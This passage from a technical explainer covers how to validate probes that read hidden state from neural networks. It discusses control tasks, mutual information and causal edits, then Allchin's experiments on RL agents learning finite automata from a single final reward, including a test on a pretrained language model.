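where $f$ is the fraction of cases above the threshold, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average levels above and below it. With levels spread evenly from 0 to 100 cm, a probe that knows only the side can guess 25 or 75 cm. It then explains 75 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. If half the levels lie evenly between 0 and 20 cm and the other half between 80 and 100 cm, the side alone explains 98 per cent.

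The remedy is to fit and score the probe separately on cases above the threshold and cases below it. The next table uses invented data to show the effect. Each network has one hidden unit that carries information about the tank. In network A the unit encodes which side of the threshold the level is on, plus noise, and in network B it encodes the level itself, plus noise.

| True level (cm) | Unit in network A | Unit in network B |
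|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| 30 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 70 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| **Correlation with level, all cases** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Correlation below 50 cm** | 0 | 0.65 |
| **Correlation above 50 cm** | 0 | 0.65 |

Over all eight cases the two networks look the same, but within a side only network B carries any information about the level.

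Testing whether a network encodes the level within each side of the threshold requires fitting a new probe on that side, because a probe fitted on all cases can miss it. Suppose one unit encodes the distance from the threshold and another encodes the side. As the level rises, distance shrinks below the threshold and grows above it, so a linear probe fitted to levels spread evenly around the threshold gives the distance unit no weight and relies on the side unit. That probe's output would not vary with the level within a side, whereas a newly fitted probe would recover the level exactly.

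When the gauge is noisy, the researcher should sort cases by the controller's decision instead of the true level. The coarse gauge, with a standard deviation of 15 cm, often misreads a level of 52 cm as below the 50 cm threshold but almost never misreads 95 cm that way. As a result, a bit recording only whether the reading is above the threshold still has a correlation of about 0.40 with the level among cases truly above 50 cm. Among cases where the controller opened the valve, that bit is constant and so can't predict the level. Sorting also narrows the range of levels in each group, which lowers every probe's score, so a fair baseline is the score of a probe fitted to the gauge reading on the same cases.

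A network could pass this test by representing only $p$, because $p$ also rises with the level within a side. The tank with two gauges can test whether a network represents the level estimate or only $p$, because different readings can give the same $p$. For example, a reading of 55 on the fine gauge gives the same $p$ as a reading of 65 on the coarse one. If the network represents only $p$, a probe for the level estimate can do no better on such matched cases than guess the average.

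In a close counterpart from language-model research, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the success labels among states at the same position and refits the probe. All 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts. The average difference in AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

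### What the controls rule out

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to training. The activations of a layer with random weights still vary with the gauge reading, and a linear probe can often recover the level from them. Random recurrent networks also keep traces of past inputs, which matters for the belief-state experiments of Hennig and colleagues in a later section. The standard control is therefore to fit the same probe to an *untrained network* of the same design. Fitting a probe to the raw observation tests whether the network has made the variable easier to read than it was in the input.

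Researchers use *shuffled targets* to break the link between inputs and answers and see what a probe scores without it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used this control on world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. They trained a control probe on the true physical state with randomly reassigned answers, then scored it against the correct answers. They expressed each real probe's average error as a percentage of the control's error. Position errors were between 0 and 7 per cent in most conditions, and velocity errors were between 3 and 22 per cent. When they restricted two of the models to a single video frame, which does not show motion, the velocity error rose to about 130 per cent.

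A flexible probe may also learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by randomly assigning one of 45 grammatical tags to each distinct English word. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. The paper defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer were about equally accurate on the real task, but their selectivity differed greatly.

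| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Shrinking the second probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. The corresponding control for the tank would assign a random label to each whole centimetre of level and keep that label fixed across episodes.

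Selectivity is still a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation. Its own probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe was the most selective. A representation that preserves each word's identity contains enough information to look up the random tag assigned to that word. Low selectivity can therefore result from rich activations or from an overly powerful probe.

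*Nonlinear probes*, such as a small network fitted to the activations, can detect variables that a linear probe misses, which reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that a variable is absent. In Allchin's experiments, linear and nonlinear probes nearly always identified the same agents as failing to represent the hidden state.

The agent's own behaviour can also distort the result. If a controller keeps the tank level between 60 and 70 cm, the probe has few other levels to learn from. *Data from random play*, in which actions are chosen by chance, cover a wider range of levels but may include situations the network rarely met in training, so it is best to report the probe's scores on both kinds of data.

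If every probe fails, the network's architecture may be unable to represent the variable. To check this, researchers can train the same type of network directly on the variable's true values, which gives a *supervised bound*. If the supervised network succeeds, as Allchin's recurrent networks did, the shortfall comes from learning by reward, not from the architecture.

### Mutual information and its weakness

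Mutual information measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the level, without committing to any particular read-out. It is defined as $I(\mathbf{h};x)=H(x)-H(x\mid\mathbf{h})$, where $H$ is entropy in bits. It cannot be computed directly from samples of a large network, but a probe provides a lower bound:

$$I(\mathbf{h};x)\ \ge\ H(x)-L,$$

where $L$ is the probe's expected log loss on new cases, also in bits. If the level falls into ten equally likely bands, $H(x)$ is 3.32 bits. A network that holds only the side leaves five bands possible, so the best probe has a loss of 2.32 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit.

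The test within one side has a simple form in these terms. Because the level determines the side,

$$I(\mathbf{h};x)=I(\mathbf{h};\text{side})+I(\mathbf{h};x\mid\text{side}).$$

The last term is 0 for the network that holds only the side and 2.32 bits for one that separates all ten bands.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises Pimentel and colleagues (2020) as arguing that a more powerful probe can tighten the bound on mutual information, which conflicts with the advice to keep probes simple. A more basic problem is that mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract, so any reversible scrambling of the activations leaves it unchanged. A hidden layer also cannot contain more information about the level than the readings that reached it, so by this measure no layer improves on the raw input. If the gauge is exact and the activations are continuous and free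 of noise, even a tiny trace of the level gives infinite mutual information.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the state of CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, with a fixed, reversible transformation. A linear probe then recovered the state poorly, while a nonlinear one still had an $R^2$ of 1. They also trained world models on scrambled states. LeWM, a model that learns by predicting its own future representations, solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, although its input contained the same information each time.

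Measuring how hard the information is to extract avoids part of this problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send the correct answers to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. A scrambled representation can then score worse than a clear one, even if both have the same mutual information with the answers.

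### Testing use by editing activations

None of these scores shows that the network uses the variable, which is what a causal edit tests. To change the decoded level from $x_{\text{old}}$ to $x_{\text{new}}$, the researcher adds

$$\boldsymbol\delta=(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}})\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}$$

to the hidden layer and lets the later layers run as usual. If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 20, raising the decoded level from 45 to 55 cm takes an edit of length 0.5. If the network uses this direction, the controller should now open the valve.

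Any large enough disturbance can change an action, so researchers repeat the test with edits of the same length in random directions. Allchin found that, in agents trained with an extra loss for predicting the hidden state, edits along the probe's direction produced the predicted action in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random directions. Agents trained on sparse reward alone gave mixed results.

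An edit meant to move the level across the threshold can't show whether a network represents the level itself or only which side of the threshold the level is on, because the action should change in both cases. To distinguish them, the researcher needs an output that varies with the level on one side of the threshold, such as the predicted reward or the probability of opening. Without such an output, the researcher needs a controller that takes its threshold as an input, so that an edit from 60 to 80 cm should change the action when the threshold is 70 cm.

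Some studies delete the probe's direction instead of moving along it, and treat a small drop in performance as evidence that the network did not need the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this inference fails. Jiang trained small sequence models to track a running quantity, such as the depth of nested brackets, and removed the direction that a probe had found. A new probe fitted to the edited activations recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. In one model, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. This can happen when a network stores the same value in two units and the probe reads only one of them, because deleting that unit leaves the other intact.

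A large drop in accuracy is no easier to interpret. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a model's accuracy by almost a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. The deletion had disrupted the format that later layers relied on without removing the information. Jiang instead removes one direction after another until no linear probe performs better than chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same size. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, against less than 3 per cent for the random subspaces. The method removes only what linear probes can find, so a nonlinear copy could remain.

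Even when an edit changes the output as expected, it may have done so by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Jiang cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which this happened.

### Value and goals in small agents

Researchers have also probed for quantities that exist only in relation to the agent, such as the value of its situation or the goal it is pursuing. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for value in agents that play Pong. The agents had one network that predicted value and another, the policy network, that chose actions. The value network outputs its estimate directly, so it was harder to determine whether the policy network also contained one.

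Contrast-Consistent Search fits a probe without labels by requiring its answers to related inputs to be consistent. One attempt to find a network's estimate of a position's value in Pong adapted this method. Because one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, a position worth 0.4 to one player should be worth −0.4 to the opponent. The probe was therefore trained to give opposite numbers for the two players' views of the same moment, with an extra term in the loss function to stop it from answering 0 every time.

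The probe found value in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features reverse when the players swap views, so they satisfy the consistency condition just as well as value does. A probe trained on the value network's outputs did find a value-like direction in the policy network, but the researchers report no numerical scores for it. This probe may also have relied on the ball's position, since value in Pong depends on where the ball is and where it is going. Scoring the probe only among moments when the ball is on the same side and moving in the same direction would help to settle this. The value network's outputs were also a crude target, because the network rated most positions as even until the ball had passed a paddle.

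Probing for goals raises a similar difficulty. In a transformer agent trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game, linear probes on the activations accurately predicted the next item the agent would gather or make. Probes on the raw observation were just as accurate, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Editing the activations along the probes' directions did not redirect the agent, but changing its weights did. After the agent was trained further on a new reward, such as one for killing cows, copying at most 1 per cent of the retrained weights into the original agent made it perform as well as the retrained one.

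### Whether probe scores predict later performance

A probe takes minutes to fit and reinforcement learning takes hours, so it would be useful if probe scores predicted how well an agent would later learn. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on nine Atari games. They trained visual encoders without any reward, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict whether a reward occurred in a given state and which action a fully trained agent took there. They then trained new agents on the frozen encoders for 100,000 steps.

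The reward probe ranked the encoders in nearly the same order as the agents' later scores. The published figures for nine set-ups give a rank correlation of about 0.93, and Zhang and colleagues report that the relationship is significant at $p<0.001$. The action probe predicted the scores less well, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for two ways of averaging the game scores. Zhang and colleagues add that the reward probe cannot rank encoders when reward is too easy to predict, for example when states with a reward look so distinctive that even a random network separates them from other states.

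Neither probe tests whether a network represents the underlying quantity. In the tank task, the best-action probe would score perfectly even if the network represented only which side of the threshold the quantity was on. The study therefore shows that features from which reward is easy to read also make a task easy to learn, but it does not show how much else those features contain.

Later studies have probed for the state itself. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), agents learn to solve sliding puzzles from images. The more accurately a linear probe could read the puzzle's state, the fewer steps an agent needed to reach 80 per cent success, with a correlation of −0.81. Difficulty may explain part of this correlation, since a larger pool of images made both the probe and the agent worse. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues,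 2026) compared nine pretrained encoders in three robot simulators. State decoding accuracy correlated strongly with the success of the resulting policies, more so than earlier measures such as image segmentation. However, these policies learned by imitating 50 demonstrations per task, not from reward.

The best predictor of an encoder's performance also depends on how the agent learns. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (2023) recommends comparing encoders with linear probes for the environment's state, and relates the probes' errors to success at imitation. When the encoder's features had to supply the reward signal, performance instead correlated strongly (0.91) with a measure of how well those features classified ordinary photographs.

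A representation from which more of the state can be read is not always more useful. Kosova and Croce (2026), in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, trained two identical encoders on video of a simulated walker, one to reconstruct the images and the other to predict hidden parts of its own representation. A linear probe on the reconstructing encoder explained 78 per cent of the variance in the walker's physical state, compared with 47 per cent for the predicting encoder. But when a model built on each encoder was fed its own predictions for many steps, its error grew to an average of 8.0 times the one-step error with the reconstructing encoder and 6.5 times with the predicting one. Kosova and Croce did not train a policy on either encoder.

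Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how reward changed when they gave LeWM the true velocities of the cart and pole in addition to video. Its velocity error fell from about 10 per cent of the control's error to 1.3 per cent, but its reward rose only from 151 to 178, far below the 757 it earned when it received the full physical state instead of video. Another model they tested, DreamerV3, earned less reward with the velocities than without them.

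## Latent state under a single reward at the end of an episode

In the one-decision tank, the controller reads the gauge at the moment it acts. In many other tasks, the agent must work out the relevant state from a long history, and it finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. Allchin, an independent researcher, designed a set of such tasks small enough to solve exactly, so he could compare each agent's reward with the best possible reward and its activations with the true state. Agents that did not represent the state usually earned little reward. Whether an agent learned the state depended on the training algorithm, the amount of training and the structure of the task.

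### Steering a hidden automaton

Each task is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a small number of states that updates its state each time it reads a symbol. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the two states record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, so a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the count is even when the episode ends and 0 if it is odd.

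At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability $c$, which is one half in most of the experiments, and otherwise the environment emits a random one. The agent sees every symbol, how much time remains, and whether it controls the current step, but it never sees the state. Suppose the environment emits 1, the agent emits 0, the environment emits 1 twice more, and the agent controls the fifth and last step. The count is then three, so the agent should emit 1. The symbols determine the state exactly, so the agent only needs to keep count.

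Because the automaton and $c$ are known, Allchin can compute the best achievable success rate, which he calls the oracle. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left under optimal play, let $\delta(q,a)$ be the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and let $F$ be the set of states that earn the reward. Then

$$V(q,0)=\mathbf{1}[q\in F],$$

$$V(q,r)=c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1)+(1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1),$$

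where the average in the last term is over random symbols. On parity with one step left, an agent in control always succeeds and a random symbol succeeds half the time, so $V=0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$ from either state. With two steps left, both possible next states are worth 0.75, so the value is again 0.75, and it stays there however long the episode is.

Allchin divides each agent's success rate by this optimum to get its *normalised reward*. An agent that wins 60 per cent of parity episodes has a normalised reward of 0.80. Random play wins half of parity episodes, which gives a normalised reward of 0.67.

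In the parity task, even and odd states have the same value until the last step, and both symbols are equally good choices, so an abstraction that preserves only the optimal action values could merge the two states. A recurrent network still has to carry the parity through those steps, because it needs the parity at the end and the earlier symbols are no longer available.

Allchin's other main tasks are counters. In mod_3, the symbols are the digits of a binary number, and the agent succeeds if the finished number is divisible by 3. The state is the remainder so far, and a new digit $a$ changes it from $q$ to the remainder of $2q+a$. Earlier choices matter more than on parity, because no single digit leads from a remainder of 2 to a remainder of 0, so the agent should avoid having a remainder of 2 with one step left. On long episodes, optimal play succeeds about 69 per cent of the time. Random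 play succeeds a third of the time, which gives it a normalised reward of 0.48.

Most of the agents are GRUs, recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the memory each new input overwrites. Allchin fits a linear probe to each trained agent to predict the true state, and reports the *probe gap*, the probe's accuracy minus the frequency of the most common state. A GRU trained directly on the correct states, which serves as the supervised bound, predicted them with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A transformer trained the same way scored only 0.54 on long parity sequences, close to chance.

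The largest possible probe gap depends on how the agent behaves. If an agent makes the count even whenever it has control, the count is even after about 75 per cent of steps, and a perfect probe can gain only 0.25 over always guessing "even". Allchin therefore also compares each agent with a *reference agent* that learns from the reward and an extra loss for predicting the true state.

### Optimisers, training time and larger counters

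Allchin initially found that agents trained with A2C learned nothing about the state. A2C is REINFORCE with a learned estimate of the value, which it subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. The algorithm may have been too weak, or a single final reward may have been too uninformative for any algorithm. Before testing these hypotheses, he wrote them down with a rule for choosing between them. He then compared A2C with PPO, which makes several limited updates on each batch of episodes and spreads credit over time more carefully. He also compared giving every step the full final reward with discounting the reward for earlier steps.

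| Optimiser and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | mod_3: reward | mod_3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full reward | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full reward | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With the credit scheme held fixed, PPO raised the reward and the probe gap on both tasks. Allchin concluded that the optimiser matters more than the credit scheme and withdrew his earlier claim that a network cannot learn the state from a sparse reward. The evidence is strong for full-reward credit on mod_3, where the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.34. It is weaker for discounted credit on the same task, where the gap rose from 0.15 to 0.21, each with a margin of error of 0.12. Each figure averages only five training runs.

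Training A2C for five times as long helped on mod_3 but not on parity. On mod_3, its normalised reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34, close to the reference agent's 0.36. On parity, the ten longer runs still averaged the score of random play, with a probe gap of 0.02. The low probe gap after the shorter mod_3 run was therefore a poor predictor of what A2C eventually learned, and the parity result might also change with even more training.

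Larger counters were harder to learn from reward. Allchin trained PPO agents on counters from mod_2 to mod_11, all of which a supervised GRU could represent perfectly, and divided each agent's probe gap by the reference agent's. The ratio was 0.83 for mod_2, 0.99 for mod_3, about half for mod_5 (a gap of 0.24 against 0.47), and 0.31 for mod_11. The extra loss improved reward little on the smallest counters but greatly on the largest. The mod_2 task is easier than expected from its place in the series, because a binary number is even whenever its last digit is 0, so the agent needs to remember only one symbol.

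### Why random symbols remove credit

Suppose an agent on the parity task chooses a symbol, and one random symbol follows before the episode ends. If the count of 1s is even, emitting 1 makes it odd and emitting 0 keeps it even. Either way, the random symbol makes the final count equally likely to be odd or even. Both choices earn 0.5 on average, so the average gradient on the agent's logit is zero.

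The agent's choice affects the outcome of every episode, because choosing the other symbol would have reversed the final parity. But the agent cannot predict the random symbol, so both choices earn the same reward on average.

At the last step no random symbol follows, so the choice does affect the average reward. But the right choice depends on every earlier symbol. A policy whose actions ignore even one of the environment's symbols wins exactly half its parity episodes, because the ignored symbol is as likely to make the final count odd as even. An agent that tracks nine random symbols out of ten therefore earns no more reward than one that tracks none. Short episodes may help the agent start learning, since training lengths range from 4 to 32 steps and a four-step episode has only two random symbols on average.

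The same problem can arise in other *permutation automata*, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity qualifies because 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 switches it. The counters for odd numbers are also permutation automata, but mod_2 is not, because a 0 leads to the same state whatever came before. An agent that loses track of the state in a permutation automaton cannot recover it from later symbols alone, though it often can in an automaton that merges states.

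Allchin derives a bound on the learning signal for an early action. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, and let $d_t$ be the difference between the chances of success after the best and the worst action at that step. The average gradient doesn't change if we subtract the same number from every action's chance of success. Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than $d_t/2$, so

$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\mid h_t\right]\right\rVert\le \tfrac12\,d_t\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\rVert\mid h_t\right],$$

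where $R$ is the final reward. This holds for any policy that sees only the past. The next step is to show that random symbols shrink $d_t$. In a permutation automaton, a random symbol averages the chances of success of different states. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which differences between those chances can survive one random symbol. It is 0 for parity and about 0.81 for mod_5. With $n$ states and $s$ steps still to come, the average difference satisfies

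$$\mathbb{E}[d_t]\le 2\sqrt n\,\bigl(c+(1-c)\sigma\bigr)^s.$$

For parity, the term in brackets is $c$, so the surviving factor is $c^s$, the chance that the agent controls every remaining step. When $c = 1/2$ and ten steps remain, this chance is about 0.001.

The second bound requires $\sigma < 1$ and assumes that the agent's later choices do not react to its current action or to the symbols that follow. A new policy that picks symbols at random satisfies this assumption, but one that has begun to learn may not. If the environment emits a symbol on parity and the agent later repeats it, the two cancel, and the earlier action affects the average reward again. Gradients from the last steps can also improve the memory that earlier steps share. Allchin therefore offers the argument as a possible explanation for why learning starts slowly, and does not claim that a sparse reward can never teach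 these tasks.

The bound is also loose. For mod_5 it exceeds 1, and so gives no information, when fewer than 15 steps remain. Allchin's exact calculation shows that, under random play, the state's influence on the chance of success roughly halves with each random symbol on the odd counters and vanishes after one symbol on parity. The influence does not decay in workflow_api, a task in which the agent must complete steps in order and then stays in a success or failure state.

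The rate is about the same for every odd counter, so it cannot by itself explain why mod_11 is harder than mod_3. Mod_11 has more states to learn, and partial control achieves less on it. Allchin measures how much partial control achieves with *control leverage*, the gain from optimal play under partial control as a share of the gain under full control. It falls from 0.54 on mod_3 to 0.33 on mod_11.

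The argument may apply less to graded quantities such as the tank's level. One random symbol can flip the parity, but a drift of a few centimetres almost never takes a tank from 95 cm to below 50. An early action that raised the level to 95 cm would therefore still affect the reward many steps later. All of Allchin's hidden states are categories, so his results do not show how well an agent can learn to track a level from a final reward, or whether it would represent the level itself or only which side of the threshold it is on.

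### Testing the warning on new automata

An automaton's transition table shows, before any agent is trained, whether the automaton is a permutation automaton. Allchin tested whether this property predicts failure on the state probe. He generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and two or three symbols, classified them from their tables, and trained five PPO agents on each. He counted an automaton as failing if average probe recovery was below 0.5. Supervised networks could represent the states almost perfectly.

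| Automata | Number | Failed the state probe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 83% |
| Non-permutation | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The difference remained when he varied the test. Between 75 and 87 per cent of permutation automata failed at recovery thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. With a nonlinear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained. When he fitted linear probes to random play instead of the agent's own behaviour, 93 permutation automata failed. He also repeated the experiment on the first 33 automata with an LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, and 22 of the GRU's 24 failures recurred.

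A probe might also fail because its target includes distinctions that no agent needs. Allchin merged states that had the same optimal value and the same optimal actions at every remaining length. This made the target coarser for 28 automata, but scoring the probes on the merged states changed no automaton's classification. The check does not cover every distinction that an agent could drop, because two states may be interchangeable at only some remaining lengths.

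As a safety check, the warning is one-sided, because a task that merges states can still fail. None of the other structural properties that Allchin tried identified which of these tasks would fail. Control leverage did not improve the prediction on new automata either. Among permutation automata, 56 of 65 with low leverage failed, as did 30 of 38 with high leverage.

Allchin chose the mixture of automata deliberately, so the overall failure rate is weak evidence of how often agents fail on tasks in general. Low-leverage permutation automata make up only about 1 per cent of random automata that pass his filter for non-trivial tasks. If agents fail on other non-permutation automata as often as they did on these 50, most failures in an unselected population could come from tasks with no warning sign. Allchin also extracted automata from seven logs of real processes, including loan applications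 and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and agents could learn all seven. The permutation automata he extracted from practical software came from checksum and divisibility rules, which he had picked because he expected them to be hard.

### Missing state and poor control

An agent can get low reward because it does not represent the state or because it represents the state but acts badly. Allchin calls the first failure a *perception gap*, which means that a supervised network can represent the state but a probe cannot recover enough of it from the reward-trained agent. In a *planning gap*, the probe recovers the state but reward stays low. If a task counts as solved when the agent's normalised reward is at least 0.85, the 153 new automata divide into 106 perception gaps, 21 planning gaps and 26 solved tasks. Raising the threshold to 0.90 moves ten tasks from solved to planning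 gaps and leaves the number of perception gaps unchanged.

Reward does not reveal which agents fail to represent the state. In mined_ean, the agent must finish a string of digits with a valid product-barcode checksum, and in ends_with_101 it must finish a binary string with 101. Agents earned nearly the same normalised reward on both, but the probe gap was 0.03 on the checksum task and 0.65 on the binary string task. The architecture can represent the state in mined_ean, which has 20 states and ten symbols, but the supervised network did so perfectly only when Allchin gave it ten times the usual amount of data. He still found no sign of the state in the reward-trained agent with linear or nonlinear probes, whether he fitted them to the agent's own behaviour or to random play.

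The two failures need different remedies. An agent with a planning gap already has the information it needs, so a loss that teaches it the state may help little. Causal edits on agents trained by reward alone gave mixed results, so it is also unclear whether those agents use a state that a probe can read.

High reward without a readable state would most easily mislead someone who looked only at performance, but it occurred in only 2 of the 106 perception gaps. In these small tasks, reward was usually low when the state was missing, as we would expect from the parity calculation. Other environments may offer more shortcuts. Suau's corridor agent, for example, could ignore the key because its own behavior made the key's presence predictable.

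### Four ways to help the network learn the state

Allchin tried to make the state easier to learn by changing the reward, the training loss, the observations or the available actions. *Oracle-based shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(q_{t+1})-\Phi(q_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ is the oracle's value for the state. This gives agents immediate credit for moving to a better state. With shaping, the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3, about the same as with a loss for predicting the true state.

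The improvement on parity is surprising. If $\Phi$ is the value computed above, it is 0.75 for both states until the last step, so the added reward cannot favour either symbol before then. At the last step, this reward adds about 0.25 after a success and subtracts 0.75 after a failure, so failures count against the chosen action. The improvement may therefore come from a better-centred final reward rather than better credit for early actions.

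Adding a loss for predicting the true state made little difference when PPO could already learn the task, but it helped with A2C and on the larger counters. Neither this loss nor the shaping can be used in most real tasks, because both require the designer to know the hidden state. Allchin also tried losses that need only what the agent observes. Predicting the current symbol did not help on parity or mod_3 and sometimes lowered reward, since the symbols are random and do not depend on the state.

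Prediction helped when the observations contained information about the state. Allchin gave the mod_5 agent an extra symbol at every step. With probability $\beta$ the symbol showed the true state, and otherwise it was a random one from the same set, but the agent was not told which. With $\beta=0.1$ and one symbol for each of the five states, the symbol shows the true state 28 per cent of the time and each wrong state 18 per cent of the time. A single symbol is weak evidence, but an agent can combine many of them with its own count.

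| Training on mod_5 | Normalised reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Extra symbol is pure noise, agent predicts it | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Extra symbol with $\beta=0.1$, no prediction | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Extra symbol with $\beta=0.1$, agent predicts it | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Final reward only, with a hold action | 0.89 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came from the observations. The prediction loss raised the probe gap from 0.38 to 0.47. It had a larger effect on episodes of 65 to 128 steps, far longer than any in training, where it raised normalised reward from 0.61 to 0.80, although results varied widely between runs.

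The hold action, a symbol that leaves the state unchanged, raised reward almost as much as the informative observations did, but its effect on the representation is uncertain. Without it, the gap averaged 0.17 over three runs that varied widely and 0.24 over a separate set of five runs, which is close to the 0.27 with it. An agent that can stop in a winning state has less need to keep counting, so some of the extra reward may come from the task being easier rather than from better memory.

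Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, independently found that the behaviour a reward encourages can matter more than how often the reward is given. Their agents had to find and remember an invisible path across a grid, where every wrong step sent them back. When the only reward was for reaching the end, agents with a GRU succeeded 14 per cent of the time and those with RetNet, a different memory architecture, 16 per cent. Rewarding each step of progress along the path raised these rates to 31 and 75 per cent. When agents were rewarded just as often for re-entering squares they already knew, the rates were only 3 and 7 per cent.

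Each extra reward for progress was also more than a hundred times as large as each one for a familiar square. Malegaonkar and colleagues measured success but did not probe the networks, so the higher scores need not mean better memory of the path. The large difference between GRU and RetNet agents under the same reward suggests that Allchin's results, which come mainly from GRUs, may not hold for other architectures.

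### The same tasks with a language model

Allchin's GRUs started from random weights, but a pretrained language model may be able to track the state before it receives any reward. He tested this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models, by presenting each episode as a text log with arbitrary names for the symbols. The model had to choose each symbol without writing out its reasoning, so it could not keep a running count in the text.

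Before any further training of the 3-billion-parameter model, a probe identified its mod_5 state with 61 per cent balanced accuracy after eight symbols, where guessing gives 20 per cent. After 24 symbols, the probe did little better than guessing. When trained directly on the true mod_5 states, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters recovered between 52 and 57 per cent of the possible improvement at eight symbols, but only 17 to 19 per cent at 24. These training results come from a single run for each model and length, and the models may be able to represent more than this training method achieved.

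PPO did not improve the model's play on eight-symbol mod_5. On an eight-symbol version of mod_7 in which the agent controlled 80 per cent of the steps, PPO improved play, but the gains did not last. Allchin calculated that an agent that remembered only the last symbol could reach at most 71 per cent of the optimum, and one that remembered the last four could reach at most 96 per cent. Six runs all spent time below the one-symbol limit. Five then rose to between 95 and 105 per cent, where values above 100 reflect sampling error. Four of these later collapsed to below random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier plateau.

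Probe accuracy did not follow these changes in reward. It was 0.87 before training. In one run it fell from 1.00 at a checkpoint near the peak to 0.46 only 15 updates later, while reward fell from 96 to 86 per cent of the optimum. In another run the state was still largely readable, with a probe accuracy of 0.78, after reward had collapsed to 6 per cent. No run combined high reward with chance-level probe accuracy, because the state was already partly readable before training at the lengths where the model could learn from reward.

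## Evidence and belief in recurrent networks

In Allchin's automata, the symbols determine the hidden state exactly, so an agent only has to keep count. In many other tasks, the observations leave the state uncertain, and the best an agent can do is hold a probability for each possible state. Several groups have compared these probabilities with the activations of trained recurrent networks. The networks often held much of this information, but some predicted reward accurately even though little of it could be read from their activations.

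### The belief state and its update

A *belief state* $b$ gives the probability $b(s)$ of each hidden state $s$ after everything the agent has observed and done so far. An agent that knows how the environment works can update its belief one step at a time. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$, and let $O(o'\mid s')$ be the probability of observing $o'$ in state $s'$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

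$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o'\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o'\mid s'')\sum_s T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator accounts for possible changes of state since the last step. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

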